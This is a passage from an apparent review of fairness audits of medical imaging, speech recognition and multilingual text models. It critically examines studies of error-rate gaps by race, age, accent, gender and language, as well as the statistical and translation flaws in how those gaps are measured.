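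Part of such a gap could arise even if a model distinguished ill from healthy patients equally well at every age. Imagine a model that outputs the correct probability $p$ of disease. By Bayes' rule,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln \Lambda + \ln\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is how many times more likely the scan's appearance is in an ill patient than in a healthy one, and $\pi_g$ is the prevalence of the disease in the patient's group. If $\Lambda = 3$, the patient's probability of disease is 43% in a group with 20% prevalence and 14% in a group with 5% prevalence. With a threshold of 20%, the model flags only the patient from the higher-prevalence group, although the two scans are equally strong evidence of disease. So a model can miss more disease in a low-prevalence group because its probabilities are correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, and a screening programme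 might reasonably prefer equal underdiagnosis rates to correct probabilities.

Lower prevalence does not explain why MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP had an AUROC of only 0.508 among younger patients. It reduces every score in the group by the same amount on this scale, which leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the younger patients' clots, but it would also flag roughly as large a share of the healthy patients in the group. The 0.508 could be a rough estimate if few younger patients had a clot, but taken at face value, it means these two models hardly work for that group.

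MedImageInsight's age gap looks more like the result of scores that shift with age. The auditors applied adversarial debiasing, which adjusts a model's features until a second model can no longer predict the patient's age from them. This cut the gap from 33.3 points to 6.9 and lowered the AUROC by only 0.011, as one would expect if shifted scores caused much of the gap. The smaller gap doesn't by itself show whether the model missed fewer clots in younger patients or more in older ones. The companion paper found the method unreliable for BiomedCLIP.

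### Ranking and threshold by race

Racial gaps in accuracy seem to depend much more on a classifier's decision threshold than on how well it ranks images. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 simple classifiers, one for each of 13 chest X-ray findings on each of nine public image models, including CLIP, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They set each classifier's threshold to detect 80% of the positive images in a validation set, then applied it to all patients.

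Within each hospital, none of the 117 classifiers had a statistically significant difference in AUROC by race. But the false alarm rate, meaning how often a classifier flagged images without the finding, differed significantly by race for 107 classifiers on MIMIC and 54 on CheXpert. On MIMIC, the median difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, compared with 6 on CheXpert.

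Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease. Among MIMIC patients under 40, the median classifier raised false alarms on 13% of images of Hispanic patients and 28% of images of white patients, but detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. Yang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in CheXzero. This pattern suggests that a shared threshold is stricter for some groups than for others, which a hospital could change without retraining the model. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether separate thresholds for each group would work.

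Their results do not rule out real differences in ranking, because on MIMIC the AUROC difference typically had to reach about 0.082 to count as significant, and the median difference was 0.060. Race differences in the share of findings detected were not significant in either hospital, so the evidence on false alarms is stronger than the evidence on missed disease. Within hospitals, however, the AUROC differed significantly by age for 64 of the 117 classifiers, which is consistent with the INSPECT result.

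Pooling patients across hospitals and treating each image as independent both had a large effect on the results. When the researchers pooled all the patients, 40 classifiers had a significant race difference in AUROC, apparently because the hospitals contributed different shares of each race group. The researchers also shuffled the race labels at random, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent found a significant difference in false alarms 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that kept each patient's images together. The version of MIMIC that Yang and colleagues used has nearly six images per patient. Their confidence intervals appear to ignore this, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

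### Supervised models and better labels

There is little evidence that foundation models are fairer than supervised models, which learn from images that people or software have labelled with a disease. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero, a foundation model, had smaller gaps than a supervised model on MIMIC but generally larger ones on the other four collections.

*Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2025) compared a supervised model with classifiers built on foundation models, using 243,331 MIMIC X-rays. It measured how much more often each one wrongly gave "no finding" to Black patients than to white patients. It used two sets of labels for the same X-rays: the usual ones, which a rule-based program extracts from radiologists' reports, and ones that a large language model extracted from the same reports.

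| Model | Race gap with rule-based labels (points) | Race gap with language-model labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| RadDino | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Google's CXR Foundation | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Better labels narrowed the race gap by 18% to 24%, more than switching from the supervised model to either foundation model did. The age gap shrank by 35% to 46%. Khosravi and colleagues think the new labels contain fewer errors. But labels are used both to train a model and to score it, so the smaller gaps could reflect a fairer model, more accurate scoring, or both.

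Lotfinia and colleagues also found that the choice of foundation model made little difference to the race gap in false alarms. The median gap, averaged over the two hospitals, was 9.2 points with the public models, 9.6 points with models they had trained on racially balanced X-rays, and 9.3 points with an untrained model whose weights were random. Since the untrained model produced nearly the same gap, the gap more likely comes from the images, the labels or the mix of patients than from pretraining.

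Studies disagree about whether training on medical images helps. *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) found that it raised overall accuracy but reduced fairness between groups, whereas Khosravi and colleagues found that it produced gaps similar to or smaller than those of the general-purpose model DINOv2.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) compared models that write X-ray reports and found the smallest quality gaps by race and age in Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. However, that model's overall quality score was only 16.1, compared with 34.3 for the paper's own model.

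### The attempt to reproduce FairCLIP

FairCLIP is a method that Luo and colleagues proposed in 2024 for making CLIP fairer when it detects glaucoma, an eye disease, in scans of the retina. It adds a penalty to CLIP's usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda \sum_{a} d(D, D_a)$$

$D$ is the distribution of similarity scores between scans and clinical notes for all patients, and $D_a$ is the distribution for group $a$. $d$ measures the distance between the two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Luo and colleagues reported that the original CLIP favoured some groups and that FairCLIP improved both fairness and accuracy.

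Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) repeated the FairCLIP experiments in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*. A classifier trained on the original CLIP's features had an AUROC of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.77 for white patients and 0.73 for Black patients. The AUROC was 0.80 for men and 0.73 for women, and 0.77 for non-Hispanic patients and 0.69 for Hispanic patients. Luo and colleagues had reported differences in the same direction, but Bakker and colleagues describe the evidence as weak. Non-Hispanic patients make up 95.8% of the data and English speakers 97.3%, so the results for the other ethnic and language groups come from very few people.

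Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight models on 3,000 similar scans and found no significant AUROC difference by race, ethnicity or sex. But the scans came from only 104 Hispanic patients, so a difference by ethnicity typically had to reach 0.097 to be significant, which is more than the 0.074 that Bakker and colleagues measured. Neither test set is large enough to show whether CLIP's features work less well for Hispanic patients.

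Bakker and colleagues found less support for the claim that FairCLIP improves fairness and accuracy. The penalty brought the groups' score distributions closer together, but predictions became no fairer overall, and the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.66, compared with 0.70 for CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning. They also found that the original code calculated the similarity scores differently from the published formula and chose the final model by its results on the test set, which tends to make a method look better than it is. Their corrected version did not reliably improve fairness or accuracy either.

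## Error rates by group in speech models

A speech model's transcript, like a diagnosis, can be checked against a right answer. The right answer is easier to obtain for speech, because people can listen to a recording and write down what the speaker said. Finding enough speakers is harder. Fifty recordings of one person, like several X-rays of one patient, are much weaker evidence about a group than one recording each from fifty people.

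### Fair-Speech and Common Voice

Much of the recent evidence on English comes from two public collections, Fair-Speech and Common Voice. For Fair-Speech, Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands on mobile devices. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes about 26,500 recordings, averaging seven seconds each. The speakers reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language.

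Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, state that the Fair-Speech speakers all read the same sentences, which would rule out differences in vocabulary. This seems to be a mistake, because Veliche and colleagues report that the speakers answered broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, in their own words, since reading aloud sounds less natural. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, also describe the recordings as spoken, not read. Word choice could explain some of the differences in error rates between groups, though probably not much, since Herron and colleagues found that the share of words outside a standard English dictionary varied little.

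Mozilla's Common Voice consists of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Volunteers can state their accent, age and gender but don't have to, and Herron and colleagues consider the labels unreliable. Some accent groups are also small. Ginjala and colleagues' test data includes 1,193 recordings from people with a US accent and 511 from people with an Indian accent, but only 99 from people with a Canadian accent and 51 from people with an African accent.

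### Three ways to turn sound into text

Modern speech models start with an encoder, which converts short slices of sound into embeddings. They differ in how they turn these embeddings into text.

Wav2Vec2, a model from 2020, has no language model. It picks the most likely character for each slice of sound and then merges the repeats. If $a_f$ is the character for slice $f$ and $x$ is the recording, the probability of a sequence of characters is

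$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_f P(a_f \mid x)$$

Whisper adds a decoder that writes the transcript one piece at a time. Each piece $y_t$ depends on the sound and on the text so far:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The decoder has learned from its training transcripts which words tend to follow which, and this helps when a word is unclear. But when the audio contains little information, the earlier text largely determines what comes next, and the model can write fluent sentences that nobody spoke or repeat a phrase over and over.

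The newest models use a large language model as the decoder. A connecting module converts the sound embeddings into a form the language model accepts, often condensing them. Because the language model was trained mostly on standard written English, it might replace unfamiliar dialect or accented speech with more standard wording.

### Black speakers' error rates in nine models

To test this, Ginjala and colleagues ran about 43,000 recordings from the two collections through Wav2Vec2, three sizes of Whisper, and five models that use a pretrained language model as the decoder. On Fair-Speech, Black speakers had the highest word error rate (WER) in every model. The gaps and ratios below compare Black speakers with whichever ethnic group had the lowest WER. The gaps use unrounded rates where the paper gives them.

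| Model | Decoder | Black speakers (%) | White speakers (%) | Lowest group (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | No language model | 41.6 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 15.3 | 1.58 |
| Whisper-small | Learned from transcripts | 18.6 | 10.5 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 4.04 |
| Whisper-medium | Learned from transcripts | 12.4 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 3.28 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 10.2 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 3.13 |
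| Qwen3-0.6B | Pretrained language model | 11.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Pretrained language model | 8.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Pretrained language model | 11.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 3.47 |
| Granite-2B | Pretrained language model | 13.4 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 2.53 |
| Granite-8B | Pretrained language model | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 2.28 |

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models do not amplify racial bias. The word error rates for Black speakers are consistent with this, ranging from 8.5% to 13.4% with those models and from 10.2% to 18.6% with Whisper. But the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the decoder.

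### Lower error rates with a higher ratio

Of the nine models, Qwen3-1.7B has the lowest word error rate (WER) for Black speakers, 8.45%, but that is still three times its WER for white speakers, 2.79%. Ginjala and colleagues call this a measurement paradox and say the model has the highest relative gap, but five of the other models have higher Black-to-white WER ratios in the paper's results.

A model can lower error rates for both groups and still widen the disparity between them, most clearly when Qwen3-1.7B replaces Whisper-large-v3. The word error rate (WER) falls from 10.25% to 8.45% for Black speakers and from 9.42% to 2.79% for white speakers. But the Black-to-white ratio rises from 1.09 to 3.03, and the gap grows from 0.8 to 5.7 points. To keep the ratio at 1.09, the WER for Black speakers would have had to fall to 3.0%. Wav2Vec2 has the lowest ratio in the table but a WER of 41.6%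 for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting each group's WER alongside any ratio.

Whisper's apparent near-equality between Black and white speakers may not be real. Veliche and colleagues had earlier tested Whisper-small on the same collection and measured a WER of 4.5% for white speakers, compared with 10.5% in the later study. For Black speakers the two studies nearly agree, at 17.0% and 18.6%. For speakers aged 46 to 65, Whisper-small's WER was 5.1% in the earlier study and 12.8% in the later one. Inserted words account for less than one point of the later study's WER for white speakers, so most of the errors must be misheard or skipped words. One possible explanation is that something in the later setup cut off part of some recordings.

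In the earlier figures, Whisper's error rate for Black speakers is 3.8 times its rate for white speakers with the small model and 2.4 times with large-v2, the predecessor of large-v3. These ratios are similar to those of the two Qwen3 models, which are 3.7 and 3.0. The earlier study also supports the finding that larger versions of Whisper are fairer across ethnic groups, since the error rate for the worst group was 3.8 times that for the best group with the small model and 2.6 times with the large one.

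### Matching speakers on other traits

Fair-Speech's groups differ in more than one trait at a time. For example, more of the recordings of Black speakers come from men than from women, while the reverse is true for Asian speakers. Whisper-large-v2 had a WER of 7.9% for men and 3.9% for women, which Veliche and colleagues attribute to women's tendency to speak in a more standard way. But if a model makes more errors on recordings of Black speakers, men's average WER will be higher even if gender has no effect, because more of those recordings come from men.

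Herron and colleagues therefore compared speakers who differed in one trait but matched on every other trait recorded in Fair-Speech. They tested Whisper-medium and two versions of Wav2Vec2, and averaged the error rates for each person's recordings before averaging across the group. After matching, the differences by age and gender were no longer statistically significant, but Black speakers still had higher error rates and white speakers lower ones. Matching also resolved the odd result that native English speakers had a higher word error rate than many non-native speakers. Among native speakers, only Black speakers had clearly higher error rates than everyone else.

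Ginjala and colleagues found that one model's word error rate (WER) on Fair-Speech was 2.4 times as high for men as for women, while on Common Voice the ratio never exceeded 1.12. The mix of speakers explains the Fair-Speech gap better than their suggestion that identical sentences exposed differences in how the models process men's and women's voices. The sentences were not identical, and the gap disappears after matching.

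Matching leaves fewer people in each group, however. Herron and colleagues estimate the number of speakers needed per group as

$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference in WER that the auditor wants to detect, and $\sigma$ is the spread in WER between speakers. The two $z$ terms depend on the rates of false alarms and missed differences that the auditor will accept. To detect a difference of 10 points with a typical spread of 15, the auditor needs about 35 speakers per group. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes four times as many, about 140. Fair-Speech has 180 Black and 124 white speakers, but only 22 Pacific Islander and 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers.

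Extra recordings from the same people add little to an estimate of a group's error rate. Ginjala and colleagues report that Whisper-small's word error rate was 15 times as high for native speakers of French as for native speakers of Filipino. But they included any group with at least 50 recordings, and Fair-Speech has about 45 per speaker, so the smallest groups may be only one or two people. They also computed confidence intervals by resampling recordings instead of speakers, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

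### Gender gaps across languages

Previous studies disagree about whether speech models work better for men or for women. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T in 19 languages on Common Voice and two other collections. They measured the gap as a percentage of men's error rate:

$$E = 100 \times \frac{\text{error}_{\text{women}} - \text{error}_{\text{men}}}{\text{error}_{\text{men}}}$$

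Both models had gender gaps in many languages, but which gender had the lower error rate depended on the language and the collection. On average, error rates were lower for women on two of the three collections. The gaps were smaller on VoxPopuli, which contains public speeches, than on the collections of people reading aloud. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) also found that gender differences in Whisper-large-v2 varied by language, and that error rates were highest in languages with little training data.

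Attanasio and colleagues tested whether differences between men's and women's voices explained the gaps. Pitch, loudness and speaking rate often differed, but they explained on average only 24% of the variation in the gap across languages, and about 3% of the variation in error across individual sentences. The types of words people used did not explain the gaps either. In languages where a simple classifier could more easily tell women from men using Whisper's and SeamlessM4T's internal embeddings, the results tended to favour women more. This correlation doesn't show what causes the gaps.

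The statistical tests appear to treat 1,000 resamples of the same recordings as separate evidence, the same flaw as in the CheXzero tests, which makes the individual gaps look more certain than they are. Whisper's error rate for speakers who identified as neither male nor female was 37% higher than for men in German but 2% lower in Spanish. These comparisons use 8 to 86 recordings per language, and the researchers call them exploratory.

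### Inserted words on Indian-accented speech

Larger versions of Whisper were fairer by ethnicity, but Ginjala and colleagues found that the largest was the least fair by accent on Common Voice.

| | Whisper-small | Whisper-medium | Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER, Indian accent (%) | 17.6 | 13.2 | 19.0 |
| Substituted words, Indian accent (%) | 12.9 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Inserted words, Indian accent (%) | 3.2 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
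| Ratio of worst to best accent group | 3.23 | 3.15 | 5.34 |
| Ratio of worst to best ethnic group (Fair-Speech) | 4.04 | 3.28 | 3.13 |

Whisper-large-v3 mistranscribed fewer Indian-accented words than the smaller versions, but it inserted far more words that the speaker had not said. Its insertion rate was 9.62% for Indian accents and 0.96% for US accents. The five models with pretrained language models had insertion rates of at most 3.07% for Indian accents. Some insertions changed the meaning, as when a speaker said "grow sea monkeys" and the transcript read "go and see what happens". In another transcript, the model kept repeating "the 1st day of".

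Whisper-large-v3 did make these errors, but the 9.62% is an unreliable estimate of how often Indian-accented speakers encounter them. The model inserted 495 words across 511 recordings, and 213 of them were repetitions. It could write up to 440 word pieces per recording, so one or two overlong transcripts could account for most of the insertions. The confidence interval for the WER, from 9% to 44%, fits this explanation. Without the inserted words, the WER would be 9.4%, lower than for either smaller version.

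Ginjala and colleagues attribute differences in accent fairness between the newer models to how much each compresses the audio before passing it to the language model. The ratio of the worst accent group's error rate to the best group's is 1.82 for Qwen3-1.7B, which compresses the audio least, 2.00 for Canary-Qwen-2.5B, which compresses it more, and 3.30 for Granite-2B, which compresses it most. The hypothesis is reasonable, but three models that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for it, and Granite-2B has a lower ratio than Qwen3-1.7B when speakers are grouped by ethnicity.

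### Noise, silence and missing sound

Ginjala and colleagues also degraded the recordings with noise, echo, inserted silence and blanked-out sound, each at three strengths. Testing nine models on two collections under these 12 conditions took 216 runs. They then divided the worst-to-best ratio on the degraded audio by the ratio on the clean audio, so a value above 1 means the relative disparity grew.

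Blanking out 30% of the sound in Fair-Speech lowered the ratio of error rates between ethnic groups in every model, to between 36% and 79% of its value on clean audio. This was hardly an improvement, because the overall word error rate rose to 33.9% even for Qwen3-1.7B and to 57.8% for Whisper-small.

More worryingly, noise widened the gap between groups in Qwen3-1.7B, which had been the fairest model by accent. At a moderate noise level, its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% for US accents. Both groups are fairly large, so their results are better evidence of the widening gap than the rise in the worst-to-best ratio from 1.82 to 2.96, which depends on the small African and Canadian groups.

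Adding silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length produced the most extreme result, raising Whisper-small's accent ratio from 3.2 to 15.0, mainly because the WER for African accents more than quadrupled. With more silence, the ratio fell back almost to its original value. In Whisper-large-v3, the longest silences lowered the WER for Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5% and raised it for English accents from 7.7% to 30.4%. These erratic changes suggest that a few recordings happened to trigger long insertions, and that chance partly determined which accent was affected.

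The evidence about the models themselves is stronger because it comes from all of Fair-Speech. With 30% of the sound missing, Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them repetitions. Whisper-large-v3 inserted 10,365 words, and Qwen3-1.7B inserted only 1,353, 3% of them repetitions. Repetitions made up less than 2% of insertions in Wav2Vec2, which does not use earlier text to choose the next character. Having a pretrained language model was not enough to prevent repetitions, since they made up about half of the insertions by the two Granite models, which include one.

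### Invented text in transcripts of people with aphasia

Natural pauses can have a similar effect to inserted silence. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that can make people pause for a long time while searching for words. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (*Careless Whisper*, 2024) used Whisper to transcribe recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive. They found that the model invented text more often for people whose recordings contained a larger share of pauses.

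According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts in a study of more than 13,000 clips contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these made-up passages, 38% were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority. In one example from Koenecke et al. (2024), the speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a passage about a "terror knife" and killing people.

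The harmful invented text appeared in roughly 50 clips, too few to change an average WER much. But a fluent false sentence in a medical or police record may do more damage than many misheard words, because a reader has no obvious reason to doubt it. WER is also undefined for a recording without speech, because it divides by the number of spoken words, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Whisper-large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings.

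*CrisperWhisper* (2024) presents a modified version of Whisper that invented no harmful text when transcribing the AphasiaBank recordings, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. Deleting any word the model timed at less than 50 milliseconds removed the repetitions.

People with aphasia also get more ordinary errors. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reports that Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for people without it. The paper's own model lowered these to 24.5% and 12.0%. The gap stayed at about 13 points while the ratio rose from 1.5 to 2.0, so here too the ratio makes a model that was better for both groups look less fair. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Whisper study, found consistently worse results for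 people with aphasia across six speech systems.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

In the pruning experiment described earlier, Kolluri and colleagues removed layers from a Whisper encoder joined to a language model, and retrained the connecting module after each cut. Removing two layers slightly lowered overall WER but raised WER for Black speakers by 0.9 points. Removing more layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers.

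Even when the overall word error rate (WER) rises, it can understate how poorly a system performs for one group. Kolluri and colleagues treated a system as usable if its overall WER was at most 40%. With six layers removed, the system met that threshold with an overall WER of 32.0%, but the WER for Black speakers was 42.8%. The gender gap in WER also grew, from 3.3 percentage points to 11.1 with eight layers removed.

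The researchers then fine-tuned the language model with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. Fine-tuning lowered the unpruned system's overall WER from 21.6% to 17.7%, but raised the ratio of Black speakers' WER to Asian speakers' WER from 1.99 to 2.20. When ten layers were removed, fine-tuning lowered the WER by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and only 3.3 points for Black speakers.

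The evidence that pruning two layers harms Black speakers is weaker than the evidence about deeper pruning. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, and their statistical test does not account for chance variation between training runs, which alone might produce a change of 0.9 points. The rise also occurred only with the largest encoder. With the two smaller ones, the first cut raised overall WER by 2.3 and 10.8 points, so a developer would have noticed the damage. The gap widens much more after deeper cuts, and it grows with every cut. But this result comes from a research system whose WER was nearly three times the 7.8% that Ginjala and colleagues measured for Whisper-large-v3.

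On Common Voice, pruning eight layers widened the WER gap between Indian or South Asian accents and US accents from 4.7 to 7.0 points, but the ratio between their WERs barely changed, from 1.42 to 1.39. In Dutch, speakers from Belgium had a higher WER than speakers from the Netherlands at every depth, and the ratio did not clearly grow.

### Spoken questions by accent

Voice assistants can now answer spoken questions directly, but a speaker's accent might affect whether they understand. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. A speech synthesiser read 120 texts in four speaking styles and 24 voices, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents. They gave each model all 11,520 recordings and checked its answers to a comprehension question about each text.

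| Accent of the synthetic voice | gpt-realtime-2, correct (%) | gemini-3.1-flash-live, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin | 88.1 | 89.8 |

Both models made about 1.9 times as many errors with the Mandarin-accented voices as with the American ones. The differences by age were smaller, at 3.2 points for gpt-realtime-2 and 2.5 for gemini-3.1-flash-live. Every voice spoke the same texts, so differences in vocabulary or question difficulty cannot explain the gaps.

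The main weakness is that all the voices came from one Google synthesiser, with only six per accent. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the result is not just a quirk of testing a Google model on Google voices, because OpenAI's model also showed the gap. That is right, but both models were tested on the same recordings, so an unnatural or exaggerated Mandarin accent could have skewed both sets of results. The researchers did regenerate the 3.1% of recordings that an automatic transcription check flagged as unclear. They also found that differences measured with the synthetic voices predicted differences on real speech fairly well, but they checked this on open speech encoders, not on the two assistants.

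### Voices and faces in the same model

Some models accept both images and sound, so an auditor can compare how they treat faces and voices. Elobaid, whose image results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller models are described above, concludes that the differences between groups are larger for audio than for images.

When Gemini guessed people's ages to within five years, its accuracy varied more across age groups from voices than from faces. On the newer Casual Conversations dataset, it ranged from 10% to 95% from voices and from 40% to 88% from faces. Gemini did best on young adults' voices largely because it guessed an age under 30 for more than half of all speakers. For gender, however, it was slightly more accurate from voices (99.6%) than from faces (97.5%). Some image tasks also had large gaps. For example, Qwen's accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% across skin tones. Whether gaps are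 larger for speech than for images therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks and models. Accuracy at guessing age or gender is also a poor measure of how well a model serves people, except in uses such as age checks.

In transcribing Common Voice recordings, Gemini had a word error rate of 15% in Spanish, 57% in Tamil and 64% in Telugu. Phi-4 Multimodal's rate in Telugu was 213%, which means it made more than twice as many errors as there were spoken words. Gemma 3n transcribed 19% of one set of English recordings in Russian. The speakers were reading from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, and Elobaid traces the errors to the text's mention of Saint Petersburg.

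Part of the gap between languages may come from using word error rate (WER) as the measure. Tamil and Telugu often express in one word what Spanish or English expresses in several, so a single wrong ending can raise the error rate more. Attanasio and colleagues counted wrong characters instead of wrong words for Japanese and Yoruba, where spelling varies or the boundaries between words are unclear.

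## Accuracy by language and dialect in text models

Word error rates are hard to compare between languages as different as Spanish and Tamil, but an auditor can ask a text model the same question in both and check the answers. A sum, for example, has the same answer in any language, so if a model gets it right in English but wrong in Tamil, the language is the likely cause. A collection of such matched questions is called a parallel test set.

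Every way of translating a test or rewriting it in a dialect can distort the result. Translators make mistakes, which can change the answer to a question and create an accuracy gap that the model didn't cause. Translation software also makes mistakes, and the style of its output may resemble the text that models trained on. For a dialect, the auditor can pay speakers to rewrite each question, but the speakers may drop a detail or make it vaguer. A program that applies grammar rules, such as removing "is" from "she is working", keeps the content but can produce sentences that no speaker would write.

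### A French gap that mostly disappeared

MGSM is a widely used set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested recent models on it. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. French has far more text online than Swahili, so its lower score suggested that something was wrong with the French test.

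Much of the problem came from the program that read the answers. French can use a dot to separate thousands, so the program read "2.000", a correct answer of two thousand, as 2. Fixing this raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The German version of "how many girls are not in the girl scout", for example, left out the "not". The team also reworded 22 of the English questions, mostly because they were ambiguous.

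| Model | English (%) | French (%) | Bengali (%) | Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 80.0 → 98.4 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 95.2 → 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 → 99.6 | 82.4 → 98.8 | 90.4 → 98.8 | 94.4 → 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 88.4 → 100.0 | 95.6 → 99.2 | 93.2 → 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4 → 100.0 | 86.8 → 98.0 | 45.2 → 91.2 | 86.4 → 91.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 97.6 → 99.6 | 84.4 → 97.6 | 82.4 → 94.8 | 75.6 → 81.2 |

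The arrows run from the original test to the corrected one. Gemma scored very low in Bengali mainly because it tended to write answers in Bengali numerals, which the program could not read.

The corrections may have removed some real gaps along with the false ones. Peter and colleagues looked for faulty translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate these questions and checked whether models could now solve them. If not, they tried again or reworded the original. A question that models failed because their Telugu was poor could have gone through the same process until they passed. The strongest models' near-perfect scores are therefore partly a result of how the questions were corrected. The repair to the number-reading program does not have this problem.

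Smaller models still have gaps between languages on the corrected test. GPT OSS 20B got one problem wrong in English and 47 in Swahili.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that translation errors mainly change models' absolute scores, not their ranking. The ranking is therefore still mostly reliable for choosing between models, but an audit compares one model's absolute scores in different languages, so translation errors directly affect the gap it measures.

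### US knowledge in translated exams

Even a perfectly translated test can be a poor measure of how well a model serves people who speak the language. MMLU, one of the most common tests of language models, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history and US law. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 2,850 of these questions. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

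High accuracy on these questions in Yoruba shows that a model can handle Yoruba, but not that it can answer questions about Nigerian law. Locally written exams would test that, but their questions differ between languages, so an auditor can't tell whether a lower score is due to the model's weaker ability in that language or a harder exam.

Singh and colleagues released a version of MMLU in 42 languages and marked which of the reviewed questions were culturally specific. They ranked 14 models on all 2,850 reviewed questions, then compared this with the rankings on each subset. Using only the culturally specific questions produced an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, compared with 3.4 using only the others. They conclude that culturally specific questions distort rankings. But 72% of the 2,850 questions are not culturally specific, so the ranking on those questions was bound to agree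 more closely with the full ranking.

The quality of the translations also varies. Fourteen languages have professional translations or corrections. Volunteers worked on another eleven, some of which may have as few as 50 questions that a person translated or corrected. For the other sixteen, including Hausa, Igbo, Shona and Somali, all the translations come from Google Translate.

Machine-translated tests may make a model look more accurate than it is. On the culturally specific questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better in Yoruba on the machine-translated test than on the human-translated one. In French, models generally did better on the human translation. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models learned their Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test overstates how well they handle Yoruba written by people. However, errors in the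 human translation could produce the same result, as the problems with MGSM show.

### Scores of models from 2025 and 2026

The newest models have high average accuracy across languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% across Global MMLU's 42 languages, and 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Such averages can hide a serious failure in one language. A model that scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the last would still average 94%.

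Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives results by language for newer models such as Fable 5.2, but as a percentage of the same model's English score, which makes gaps look small. For example, if a model scores 94% in English and 95% of that in another language, its accuracy in the second language is 89.3%, and it makes 1.8 times as many errors as in English.

In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 43 languages, using official translations of questions from PISA, the international test for 15-year-olds. With the models set to reason at length, GPT-5.1's accuracy ranged from 90.4% in Bulgarian, Greek and Spanish to 100% in German. Claude's ranged from 88.0% in Greek to 100% in seven languages, including English, Georgian and Turkish.

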